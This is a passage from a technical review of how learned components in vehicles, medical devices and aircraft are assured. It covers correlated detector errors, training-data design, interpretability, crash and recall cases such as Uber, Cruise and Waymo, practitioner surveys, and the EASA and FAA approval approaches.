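| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 76.8% | 14.5% | 3.6% | 0.72 |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 72.6% | 9.6% | 3.4% | 0.41 |
| FCOS and SSD | 67.8% | 7.1% | 3.9% | 0.20 |

The two versions of YOLO share most of their errors, while FCOS and SSD, which have quite different designs, share far fewer. An inspector who only counted detectors would give every pair the same credit.

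Lockfisch and colleagues cite a rule that leads to a similar estimate. Under this rule, two independently trained copies of a model disagree about as often as each is wrong, provided that their confidence is accurate on average. On a yes-or-no question, they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. If each copy misses 1% of pedestrians, they disagree on about 1%, so each misses about 0.5% alone and both miss the other 0.5% together, which gives their errors a correlation of about 0.5.

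The system must also combine the outputs well, although no voting rule can recover a pedestrian whom all the detectors miss. For 95.6% of the objects in the simulator, at least one of five detectors was right. But when Nagao and Machida accepted every object that any of the five reported, the average precision was 0.563, lower than the 0.588 of the best single detector. Accepting only objects that at least two of four detectors reported gave 0.609.

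Disagreement between models is a useful warning. Lockfisch and colleagues recommend letting a group of models answer only when most of them agree, and referring other cases to a doctor. This catches cases where the diagnosis depends on the seed, but misses those where every model makes the same mistake.

If the detectors were independent, redundancy would also greatly reduce the testing needed. For a joint miss rate below 1 in 10,000, each detector would only have to miss fewer than 1 in 100, and about 370 encounters without a miss would be enough to show this for each detector. But the team would also have to show that the correlation is no higher than about 0.01. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, this takes about 27,000 encounters, almost as many as the 30,000 needed to test the pair directly.

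For conventional components, engineers compare the two designs and look for shared parts, such as a common power supply or software library. They can do the same with the sensors around a learned component. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors. For example, low sun can blind a camera without affecting a radar. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that a software fault can freeze or delay the data before the system combines them, and extra sensors may not help with that. For two networks, the closest equivalent to a list of shared parts is a record of their training data and basic designs. This record can suggest a common weakness, but engineers have to test the networks together to measure it.

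### Training data, records and safeguards as substitutes

Kuwajima and colleagues argue that engineers can design the training data, though not the parameters. At the time, they knew of no widely accepted process for designing the data. ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's 2024 document on AI in road vehicles, now describes a life cycle for data sets that includes safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance.

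Suppose a detector has to recognise children at dusk within 50 metres. The data design might call for 2,000 images of at least 100 different children, spread evenly over the distances, with every tenth child partly hidden. If the team collects 2,000 images of only 12 children, a reviewer can find the gap by counting, before anyone trains a model. The design can also guard against a suspected shortcut. If most of the images come from the street outside a school, the network might learn to recognise the street instead of the children, so the team can add images of the same street without children and of children elsewhere.

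This restores part of the lost traceability. An engineer can trace a requirement to the images that represent it, then to the test results for similar images. If the results are poor, she knows which part of the data to examine. Kuwajima and colleagues want teams to work this way, finding a model's weak points and then collecting data to address them. They point out that an earlier rule, to add data when a model does well on training data but poorly on test data, doesn't specify what kind to add.

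However, a data design specifies only the training data, not the resulting model. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty networks on the same images, and the networks behaved differently under stress. A reviewer can confirm that the data set matches its design and still not know which of many possible models the training produced.

Recorded training settings narrow the possible models down to one, since a team can use them to repeat the training. An investigator who suspects that one batch of images caused the detector to ignore dark coats can also use the record to retrain it without that batch and see whether the fault disappears. She should repeat this with several seeds, because a single new model might differ by chance.

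Engineers do have a complete design specification for one later step. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers train a model on powerful computers and then transfer it to an aircraft's more limited hardware, which can introduce subtle differences. The trained network specifies the correct result for the transferred version, so engineers can feed both versions the same images and compare the outputs number by number. This shows whether the transfer was faithful, but a faithful copy also contains every fault of the original.

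Another approach is to accept that the network has no design specification and to enclose it in code that has one. Kuwajima and colleagues suggest rule-based safeguards because a model becomes harder to improve as its accuracy approaches 100%. SMIRK's rule engine is an example. A reviewer can trace its rule for rejecting detections of pedestrians in mid-air to a requirement, cover it with tests and change it without retraining the network.

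SMIRK's rules can only reject detections, so they don't help when the network misses someone. Braking in those cases requires a separate path to the brakes. Suppose conventional radar software brakes for any obstacle within 10 metres. On a dry road, with a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared and ignoring any delay, a car travelling at 16 metres per second would hit a pedestrian 10 metres ahead at about 10 metres per second. The collision would still be dangerous, but it would have 62% less energy than an unbraked one, and this benefit doesn't depend on anything inside the network. The drawback is that the car would brake more often for harmless objects.

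### Comparing interpretability with a design specification

A design specification describes how a component should work, and interpretability helps people find out how the finished component works. An engineer uses both when comparing the component with the plan.

| Question | Design specification | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| How should the component work inside? | Yes | No |
| Why did it produce this output? | Narrows the search to a part or step | Yes for readable models, sometimes for large networks |
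| Does it do anything that nobody asked for? | Provides the standard for comparison | May reveal the unwanted behaviour |
| What will a modification affect? | Yes | Only for readable models |
| Could two components fail together? | Reveals shared parts and data | May reveal reliance on the same features |
| What must the component do, and where? | No | No |
| How often will it fail on the road? | No | No |

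Interpretability can largely replace a design specification when the model is small. If training produces a decision tree with 20 branches, an engineer can write the branches down as rules and review them like any other code. She can trace each rule to a requirement, test every branch and correct one without changing the others. Someone still has to judge whether the rules are right, because a documented rule can be unacceptable, such as one that rejects every object wider than it is tall.

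For large networks, explanations can replace only part of a design specification. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) cites a method that detects underspecification by comparing the explanations of several models from the same training process. If one copy of a detector relies on legs and another on heads, training has left open a choice that a designer would have made. The study itself looks for cases in prostate cancer models where the predicted risk should rise or fall steadily with a measurement but doesn't. Once an explanation reveals such a reversal, engineers can add a rule against it to the specification and check every later model.

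An explanation of a model may not hold after retraining. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that equally good models often give conflicting accounts of which features matter, and *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) treats this variation as distinct from differences in the models' predictions. A design specification applies to every product built from it, but a heat map from last month's detector may no longer be accurate for this month's, even if both have the same test score.

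A design specification can replace interpretability when people only need to know which part failed. Suppose a car with SMIRK's design hits a construction worker. The specification describes the outputs of the radar, the detector, the anomaly detector and the rule engine. An investigator with the stored outputs can check them in order and find that the detector recognised the worker but the anomaly detector rejected the image. She has located the fault without understanding either network, and the makers can retrain the right one.

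Neither a design specification nor interpretability helps if the requirements are wrong. If nobody has decided whether the detector must recognise a person lying on the road, a perfect design document would describe how to build the wrong component, and a perfect explanation would show that it works as built. Neither provides a failure rate for rare cases, because that rate depends on how often those cases occur.

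In the DENSO count, interpretability affects three elements and design specification affects two. That difference is too small to show which factor matters more, given how much the two overlap.

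## What do accidents and recalls show?

The DENSO count can't show which deficiency injures people. Investigators of accidents and recalls start with the harm and look for its causes.

Two US agencies handle most accident investigations and recalls for road vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents and determines a probable cause, but cannot order changes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can require recalls, which for automated driving are usually software updates. NHTSA's inquiries begin with a preliminary evaluation, which it can upgrade to an engineering analysis, but neither stage means it has found a defect.

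Almost any crash could count as a failure of requirements, since every car ought to avoid collisions. A case below therefore counts as one only if the makers apparently left out a situation or a response, or provided for it wrongly. It counts as a failure of robustness if the system had trouble with a disturbed or unusual input, and as a failure of design specification or interpretability if the lack of either let a fault in or made it harder to remove.

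### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dry, lit road away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the automated system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away, but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

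One reason was a gap in the requirements. The software had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk, as Smart Cities Dive reported from the investigation. Its label for Herzberg also kept changing. Each new label reset the tracking, according to *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, so the software lost the evidence that she was moving into the car's path. The software didn't need to recognise a pedestrian to avoid this second fault, because two positions a second apart are enough to estimate an object's speed, whatever its label.

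The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 40 mph. By then, avoiding the crash required more than Uber allowed its braking system to do, and the design ruled out emergency braking that would only have made the crash less severe. If the car had braked fully after a 0.3-second delay, decelerating at 8 m/s², it would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph instead of 39, with 78% less energy. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking.

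Engineers made these poor design decisions deliberately, and investigators could reconstruct them afterwards, so the decisions are not examples of a missing design specification.

Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). If so, the sensor data were good enough, and observation noise was probably not the main problem. But Uber was describing a situation it already knew, so its claim is weak evidence of how the new software would have handled the next unexpected pedestrian.

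The NTSB named the human operator, not any of the four deficiencies, as the probable cause. She was looking at her phone, and would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been watching the road. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators. It found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the system's known limitations, including its inability to classify a pedestrian crossing in the middle of a block and predict her path.

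### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres and injuring her further.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles that November. Its collision-detection software had classified the impact as a side collision, and the programmed response was to leave the traffic lane. That response makes sense after a minor sideswipe, but it depends on the assumption that nobody is under the car. This assumption, D in the notation used for requirements, was false. The repaired software keeps the car stationary in such cases.

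The case also shows that test driving can easily miss an error that rarely causes a collision. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A test fleet would need to drive roughly 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and Cruise's driverless cars had covered far fewer. An engineer could have found the false assumption without any driving by asking what might be under the car before it moves.

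Cruise's early reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

NHTSA's largest open inquiry into automated driving concerns Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which the driver must supervise. The agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the inquiry covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the agency is examining six more incidents that may be related.

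The system uses only cameras to detect the road ahead. When Tesla began dropping radar in 2021, it added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor that should warn the driver when the cameras can no longer see well enough. In the crashes NHTSA has reviewed, the monitor either did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more such crashes, and in each one the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

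Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

Glare and dust are observation noise. NHTSA describes them as relatively common, so they are hardly rare cases. Whether missing requirements also contributed depends on what Tesla had written down. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, which conditions it cannot recognise, and how long it takes to warn the driver. If Tesla had set such limits and the cars failed to meet them, the main fault lies in robustness. If Tesla had set no such limits, nobody could have checked the monitor properly, and missing requirements also contributed.

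Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would require the mileage driven in each mode, which NHTSA has asked Tesla to provide by month. NHTSA believes the crash count could also be too low, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the inquiry as continuing after a further crash in October 2026, in which a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with the system on. Investigators had not confirmed that it was on, so the crash should not yet be included in any count.

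### Stopped vehicles and comma.ai

The company comma.ai sells devices that owners fit to their cars to run openpilot, open-source software that steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision. On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 30,000 devices after five crashes into stopped or slow-moving vehicles. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that three people died in two of the crashes and 11 others were injured. NHTSA's early review suggests that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" the vehicles.

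The phrase "detected or responded" covers two different faults. A detector that misses a stopped vehicle has a robustness problem. If the detector finds the vehicle but the software doesn't brake, the fault may lie in the requirements for the response. NHTSA has not yet said which fault occurred.

In one fatal crash, in February 2026, a Toyota fitted with a comma device hit a stopped emergency vehicle on a Louisiana highway. The device appeared to be running third-party software, according to comma.ai. Because comma.ai's code is open source, drivers can use modified versions that the company never tested.

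The NTSB also investigated two fatal crashes in early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars, driving in a partially automated mode, hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. A single driver may seldom encounter a car stopped in a highway lane, but a fleet of thousands will encounter many, so engineers can easily foresee the situation even though it is rare in training data.

Both systems also depend on the driver watching the road, which no road sensor can check. According to Lambert, comma.ai advertises software that can drive "for hours without intervention", while its fine print requires an alert driver. The longer drivers go without having to intervene, the more reason they have to stop watching, so the product may undermine the attention its safety depends on.

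### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's driverless taxis have no such supervisor, and the company has filed at least six recalls since May 2025. The first followed low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers and covered 1,212 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Waymo had replaced the recalled software six months earlier, so the date of a recall may not show when the cars were dangerous.

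The second, filed in December 2025, concerned school buses. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo's cars stopping or beginning to stop, then driving on while the lights were still flashing or the bus's stop arm was still out. The cars had evidently responded to the bus, so poor recognition does not fully explain the failure. The report also mentions features that keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles, and that requirement may have interfered with the requirement to stay stopped for the bus.

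*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the defect affected software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release. An update may therefore have introduced it, and side effects of updates are harder to trace without a design specification.

Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry because most of the reported incidents had occurred after the fix. The fix did not remove the problem, but it may have reduced it. The faulty releases were in use for about three months, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the new inquiry. If 60% of the incidents occurred after the fix, the daily rate would have fallen by about 62%, without adjusting for school holidays, closer scrutiny or changes in fleet size. In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety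 violations*, Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA is still trying to identify the cause, and the NTSB is separately investigating incidents with school buses in Austin, Texas.

Flooding prompted the third recall, of 3,791 vehicles. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed, and drove in. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the water swept the car away and that nobody was hurt. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the cars may slow but not stop after detecting water that could be too deep to cross. The failure was therefore in how the car responded to the water, since detection had worked at least in part.

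As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, in effect narrowing the operational design domain. According to NHTSA's recall letter, the full remedy was still under development. The interim approach is sensible as long as forecasts and maps predict where the water will be, but a flash flood on an unlisted road would still put the car in the same situation.

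Failures in roadworks have proved harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (July 2026) concerns cars driving at speed in freeway construction zones because the software either prioritised hazards wrongly or failed to recognise the zone. In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways after a series of such incidents, and the company stopped freeway service across the country.

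The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes two more recalls, which Waymo filed on 19 November. The first covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo attributes this to unusual circumstances, reports no collisions or injuries, and is still working on a remedy. The second followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had already completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

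Recalls are a poor measure of how dangerous a fleet is overall. Waymo filed these recalls while its cars were having far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. But the recalls show which faults remain. In the cases involving school buses, floodwater and the officer, the car had begun to respond correctly before it went wrong, so a better detector alone would probably not have been enough in any of the three.

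### Recalls of medical devices

Medical device recalls provide a larger sample, with less detail about each case. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in JAMA Health Forum in 2025, examined 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised. Sixty of them (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error, followed by delay or loss of function.

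A diagnostic error, like a missed pedestrian, is a symptom that can have different causes. For example, a device might misread scans from one manufacturer's machines because its makers never specified which machines it must support, or because they did but trained a model that couldn't handle the difference in contrast. Some recalls may also have nothing to do with the learned model, because the recalled device can be a whole scanner, of which the model is only one part.

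The early timing of the recalls is more informative. Many of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, meaning a test on patients or their data, so hospitals may have been the first to try them under realistic conditions. The early recalls are consistent with a lack of requirements for test data, but also with weak robustness that a proper trial would have exposed. The study therefore supports earlier testing more clearly than any ranking of the four deficiencies.

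### The road cases by factor

In the table, "yes" means official documents or the maker's own account describe the factor's contribution fairly directly. "Possible" means the published facts are consistent with the factor having contributed but don't establish that it did. A dash means nothing published so far suggests that the factor contributed.

| Case | Requirements and preconditions | Observation noise | Rare case | Design specification | Interpretability |
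|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Yes | – | Possible | – | – |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Tesla, poor visibility (open) | Possible | Possible | – | – | – |
| comma.ai, stopped vehicles (open) | Possible | – | Possible | – | – |
| Waymo, gates and chains | – | – | Possible | – | – |
| Waymo, school buses (open) | Possible | – | – | Possible | Possible |
| Waymo, flooded roads | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
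| Waymo, construction zones and closed lanes | Possible | – | Possible | – | – |
| Waymo, police directing traffic | Possible | – | Yes | – | – |

Requirements appear in eight of the nine rows, and so does at least one form of weak robustness. Design specification and interpretability appear in one row each. If only the "yes" entries count, requirements and robustness have three each and the other two factors have none. Requirements and robustness also lead in the DENSO count, and this count is no better at showing which of the two ranks higher.

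The table separates the two forms of robustness, with rare cases in seven rows and observation noise in one. Sensors may explain part of this difference, because Uber, Cruise and Waymo cars all carried lidar as well as cameras, while Tesla relies on cameras alone. However, the noise row covers over 3.2 million vehicles, several hundred times as many as any Waymo recall.

Nine rows are a small sample, and five come from one company. Three concern open inquiries, which NHTSA may close without finding a defect. Someone else could also fill in the cells differently. For example, a reader who thinks every driver should expect roadworks would remove "possible" from the rare-case column for construction zones.

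Hindsight makes requirements in particular look important, because once investigators know that a woman was under the Cruise car, they can easily write a rule that would have protected her. A fairer test is whether a competent team could have written the rule beforehand. A team could easily have done so for school buses and for people crossing away from crosswalks. The Cruise collision is less clear, because an unusual sequence of events put the woman under the car.

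### What the official record leaves out

Makers know far more about the causes than they publish. Waymo's recall reports on flooding and construction zones leave blank the field for the cause. They describe what the cars did, but an outsider can't tell whether a neural network or hand-written code was responsible. Some of the faults in the table may therefore not involve a learned component.

Accident and recall records also understate the importance of interpretability and design specification, because a lack of either is unlikely to appear as the direct cause of a crash. Without them, engineers take longer to find and repair faults. For example, if a fault causes two incidents a month, a team that understands the software might repair it after one month, while a team that doesn't might need ten. The second team's cars would then have 20 incidents instead of two. Slow diagnosis would account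 for 18 of them, but a regulator would file all 20 under the original fault.

The school-bus recall may be a real example. The first fix only partly solved the problem, and a year later NHTSA still listed finding the cause among its aims. But an opaque model is only one possible explanation. Waymo may have found the fault quickly and repaired it too narrowly, or the later incidents may have a different cause.

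Better records would help distinguish these explanations. After the Ford crashes, the NTSB repeated an earlier request that new vehicles with automated controls record whether the automation was active and what it did before and during a crash. Such data would have shown whether Tesla's system was on in Fairfield.

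## What do engineers and approving bodies put first?

Surveys of engineers and approval rules cover the period before release, which accident and recall records leave out.

### Five surveys of practitioners

Only one of the five surveys considered here, the oldest, was aimed specifically at people in safety-critical work. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports answers collected from 49 practitioners in July and August 2017. Twenty worked mainly in the car industry and 14 in aerospace. None considered themselves an expert in machine learning, and eight said they knew nothing about it.

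The other samples are broader. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024) is based on 188 complete responses, collected from 25 countries in early 2022. Banking, healthcare and logistics were among the most common sectors. The 30 practitioners who answered Abdelkader and colleagues had mostly built other kinds of software, such as health, education and finance apps. Lewis and colleagues invited people from organisations that included a government technology centre, a software research institute and a large industrial company, and 22 of them completed the survey. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) uses answers from 128 respondents in July and August 2026. More than half were aged 18 to 24, and about 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness.

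The table shows the results that come closest to the four deficiencies.

| Survey | Question | Robustness | Interpretability | Requirements | Design records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borg and colleagues, 2017 answers | How important is each of seven challenges? | "Extremely important" for 29 of 49, the highest | Median one step lower | Median one step lower | Not asked |
| Kalinowski and colleagues, 2022 answers | Which non-functional requirements play a major role? | Reliability: 43% | Explainability: 38% | Rated the most relevant and most complex phase of a project | Not asked |
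| Abdelkader and colleagues | What are your five main problems? | Data unlike the training data: 17 of 30 | 17 of 30 in production, 20 of 30 during integration | Not asked | Too little documentation of how the model works: 14 of 30 |
| Lewis and colleagues, 2025 answers | How important is each of 30 attributes? | In the top five | Explainability in the bottom five | Not asked | Nearest attribute in neither group |
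| Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026 answers | Should a robustness audit include this? | Stress testing: 81% | Explainability: 80% | Stating intended use and limits: 77% | Describing the data and their history: 81% |

### Robustness ranks high, partly because the word is broad

Survey respondents rated robustness highly when asked about it directly. In the 2017 survey, it was the only challenge with a median rating of "extremely important". Twenty-nine people chose that rating, 69% of those who rated it, and seven gave no rating. Deliberate attacks seemed the least urgent challenge, by a small margin.

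Borg and colleagues also held six workshops with Swedish carmakers and their partners, and noticed that participants tended to use "robustness" to mean "something you can trust". When discussing a camera that detects animals on the road, participants wanted it neither to miss an animal nor to trigger needless braking, even at dusk, in rain or in glare. Almost any wrong output in difficult conditions would show a lack of robustness in this sense. Few engineers would call such robustness unimportant, so a high rating doesn't show whether they were worried about noise, rare cases or conditions that nobody had specified.

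The top five attributes in the survey by Lewis and colleagues were reliability, testability, deployability (whether a team can put the component into service without unexpected side effects), functional correctness and robustness. Three of these concern whether the component keeps producing correct outputs. The survey had only 22 respondents, so a few different answers could have changed which attributes were in the top five.

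Respondents in this sample also disagreed about whether it was important to consider risks to health and safety, which engineers who build brakes would be unlikely to do. Lewis and colleagues suggest that respondents may have expected someone else to handle these risks, for example during data collection. Whether or not that is the reason, the ranking is weak evidence about what the makers of a pedestrian detector would put first.

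The 2026 survey can't be used to rank robustness against the other factors, because every question was about robustness audits. It barely ranks the parts of an audit either, because respondents could approve as many of the 43 proposals as they liked, and between 72% and 88% of them agreed with each one. In the table, stress testing is only one person ahead of explainability, with 104 supporters to 103.

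### Why explainability comes out both first and last

When Abdelkader and colleagues asked about problems with integrating a model into a larger system, the most common answer was lack of explainability. In production, the most common problem was silent failure, in which a model gives a wrong answer without warning. Lack of explainability and data unlike the training data tied for second. Yet Lewis and colleagues found explainability to be among the five least important attributes. The other four concern moving, replacing or reusing a component.

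Much of the contradiction arises because Abdelkader and colleagues asked what causes trouble, while Lewis and colleagues asked what is important. An engineer may struggle to explain a detector's mistakes and still consider it more important that the detector finds pedestrians. Lewis and colleagues' respondents also rated explainability and interpretability among the five hardest attributes to test. Some may have given them low importance because they saw no practical way to check them, but the researchers did not ask for reasons.

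Expertise may also affect these priorities. In the 2017 survey, people who knew more about machine learning tended to rate transparency as more important (rank correlation 0.61). Borg and colleagues report no such link for robustness or requirements. Eleven of the 49 respondents gave no rating for transparency, compared with seven for robustness. A sample with more machine-learning specialists might therefore have rated transparency and robustness more similarly.

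Kalinowski and colleagues let survey respondents choose several non-functional requirements, which are requirements about how well a system works rather than what it does. Data quality came first at 70%, followed by reliability (43%), system performance (41%) and explainability (38%). Data quality is clearly ahead, but reliability is not clearly ahead of explainability, because the usual margin of error with fewer than 200 respondents is about seven percentage points either way. The published 95% confidence intervals, 42.5% to 42.9% for reliability and 37.5% to 38.0% for explainability, are far too narrow for a survey of this size. They measure how precisely 1,000 computer-generated resamples determine their own average, so running more resamples would narrow them further without adding any respondents.

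### Requirements and data trouble engineers more than the lists suggest

Most of these surveys asked about properties of a component, so they didn't cover problems such as a missing requirements document. Kalinowski and colleagues also asked about seven phases of a project. Respondents rated understanding the problem and its requirements as both the most relevant and the most complex phase, ahead of collecting data and training the model. When asked which requirements tasks were hardest, 67% chose managing customers' expectations and 57% chose aligning the requirements with the data.

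Requirements are often incomplete, perhaps because requirements engineers rarely handle them. In the same survey, only 11% of respondents said that requirements engineers did so, while 56% named project leaders and 55% data scientists. About 17% said that their projects did not document requirements at all. That figure probably overstates the problem in cars and aircraft, since a maker of safety-critical products could hardly work without documented requirements.

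The survey's 70% for data quality could count towards two of the four deficiencies, those in requirements and in design, because the survey did not separate concerns about test data from concerns about training data. The DENSO study proposed treating test data as requirements and training data as design. Under that proposal, unrepresentative test images are a requirements problem, and wrong labels in the training images are a design problem.

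None of the surveys asked directly about design specifications. The closest evidence comes from Abdelkader and colleagues' survey of 30 respondents, in which 14 complained of too little documentation on how a model works, 14 on how its developers trained it and on which data, and 13 on how to use it. Nineteen had trouble keeping track of model versions. Inadequate design records therefore cause everyday difficulties, even though no ranking includes them by name.

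Research priorities have not matched engineers' concerns. Borg and colleagues reviewed 64 papers and found that the proposed solutions addressed transparency more often than any other challenge, while none addressed requirements specification. When the survey's respondents were asked about the prominence of transparency, eight of the 16 who commented said it did not match their expectations, and some of these eight considered robustness or requirements more important.

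### EASA wants assurance of the learning process

Aviation has the most detailed approval demands for learned components. EASA's guidance centers on *learning assurance*. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote the definition: all the planned and systematic work that shows, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalize to new data and be robust.

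Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for preparing the data, training the model and checking it, which makes a W. The maker of a camera system that recognises runways would have to do the following, among other things:

- define quality requirements for the data and check the data against them
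- test the model on independent data that represent the conditions of use
- give a numerical limit for how much performance could drop on new data
- examine the effects of noise and unusual conditions
- show that moving the model to the aircraft's computer does not degrade it
- document every step from the raw data to the delivered model.

The last of these is a design record.

EASA also wants developers and certifiers to have enough technical insight to justify and debug the model, and pilots or controllers to be able to interpret its outputs. An applicant can choose a more interpretable type of model or add explanations such as heat maps. EASA does not rule out opaque networks, but if full insight is impossible, it expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

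In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants, which give a sense of its priorities. The first questions cover what the system is for, the boundaries of its operating domain and what it should not be used for. Questions about data, robustness and human oversight follow. EASA says the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context, so less explanation may be enough where nobody has to act on an output.

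### The FAA wants measurements of the finished model

The US Federal Aviation Administration has described six characteristics at meetings with industry. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency expects applicants to set requirements for each one and then provide evidence that the deployed system meets them.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Closest deficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | Requirements, because someone must state the expected outputs |
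| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Requirements and preconditions |
| Expected error | The statistical error when the model makes predictions | Robustness, if the test data include difficult conditions |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good an output is | Robustness |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | Robustness to observation noise |
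| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Requirements and rare cases |

"Precision" has a different meaning here than in tests of detectors, and sensitivity is close to what EASA calls stability.

Neither interpretability nor a design specification is on the list, but the FAA has not dismissed interpretability altogether. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency's 2024 roadmap calls for evidence that a system's decisions can be traced to requirements and that people can understand *or* oversee them. An applicant could therefore rely on oversight where understanding is not possible.

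The FAA also accepted design records in the one approval that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe in detail. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, developed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company gave the FAA an overview of the network's design, operating domain, data, training procedure (including tools and settings), and test results. The FAA and the company then agreed on how to show compliance and recorded the agreement in an issue paper, a document the FAA uses to settle new questions in a single project.

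This was a favourable first case because the network only gives advice and replaces an algorithm that needs more computing power. If that algorithm is accurate, engineers can run it to get the expected output for any input, which makes precision and data completeness much easier to measure. Nobody has such an algorithm for recognising pedestrians or runways, so people have to label the expected outputs image by image.

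### Should approval depend on the process or the product?

European and American standards bodies are jointly writing a standard for machine-learning components in aviation, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its supporters hope that European and American regulators will both accept it, as they accept DO-178C for conventional software. Otherwise, a manufacturer might have to prove the same component safe in two different ways.

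The FAA objects that the draft emphasises the development process rather than the evaluation of the component that ends up in the aircraft. Work by D'Amour and colleagues supports this objection. They trained fifty networks in the same way, but the networks behaved differently in stress tests, so an auditor would have to test the delivered network itself.

The opposite argument is that some failures are too rare to measure. For large passenger aircraft, regulators generally accept a catastrophic failure no more often than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without such a failure (three divided by the failure rate). Makers of conventional aviation software therefore follow a demanding process and keep records that auditors can inspect, rather than trying to measure the software's failure rate.

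The strength of each argument depends on how severe a failure would be. Aviation engineers give each component an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The usual limit for failures with "major" consequences, which correspond to level C, is about one in 100,000 flight hours. Showing that a function meets this limit takes 300,000 flight hours, which 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would accumulate in one year. The comparison is rough because these limits apply to failures of aircraft functions rather than to a network alone, but it still shows that measurements of the finished product can provide much of the evidence needed at level C but not at level A.

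For now, the agencies are limiting themselves to cases where measurement is practical. EASA initially accepts only learned components that are below levels A and B and were trained before release on labelled examples. The FAA likewise starts with less critical functions and with models that stay fixed after release. The altitude network was at level D. The first edition of ED-324 covers only levels C and D, because its drafters have not agreed on how to handle A and B.

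EASA needs the standard in time for its own rulemaking. It wants the standard to cover air traffic management as well as aircraft, to address learned components from end to end, and to reflect a wide range of industrial experience.

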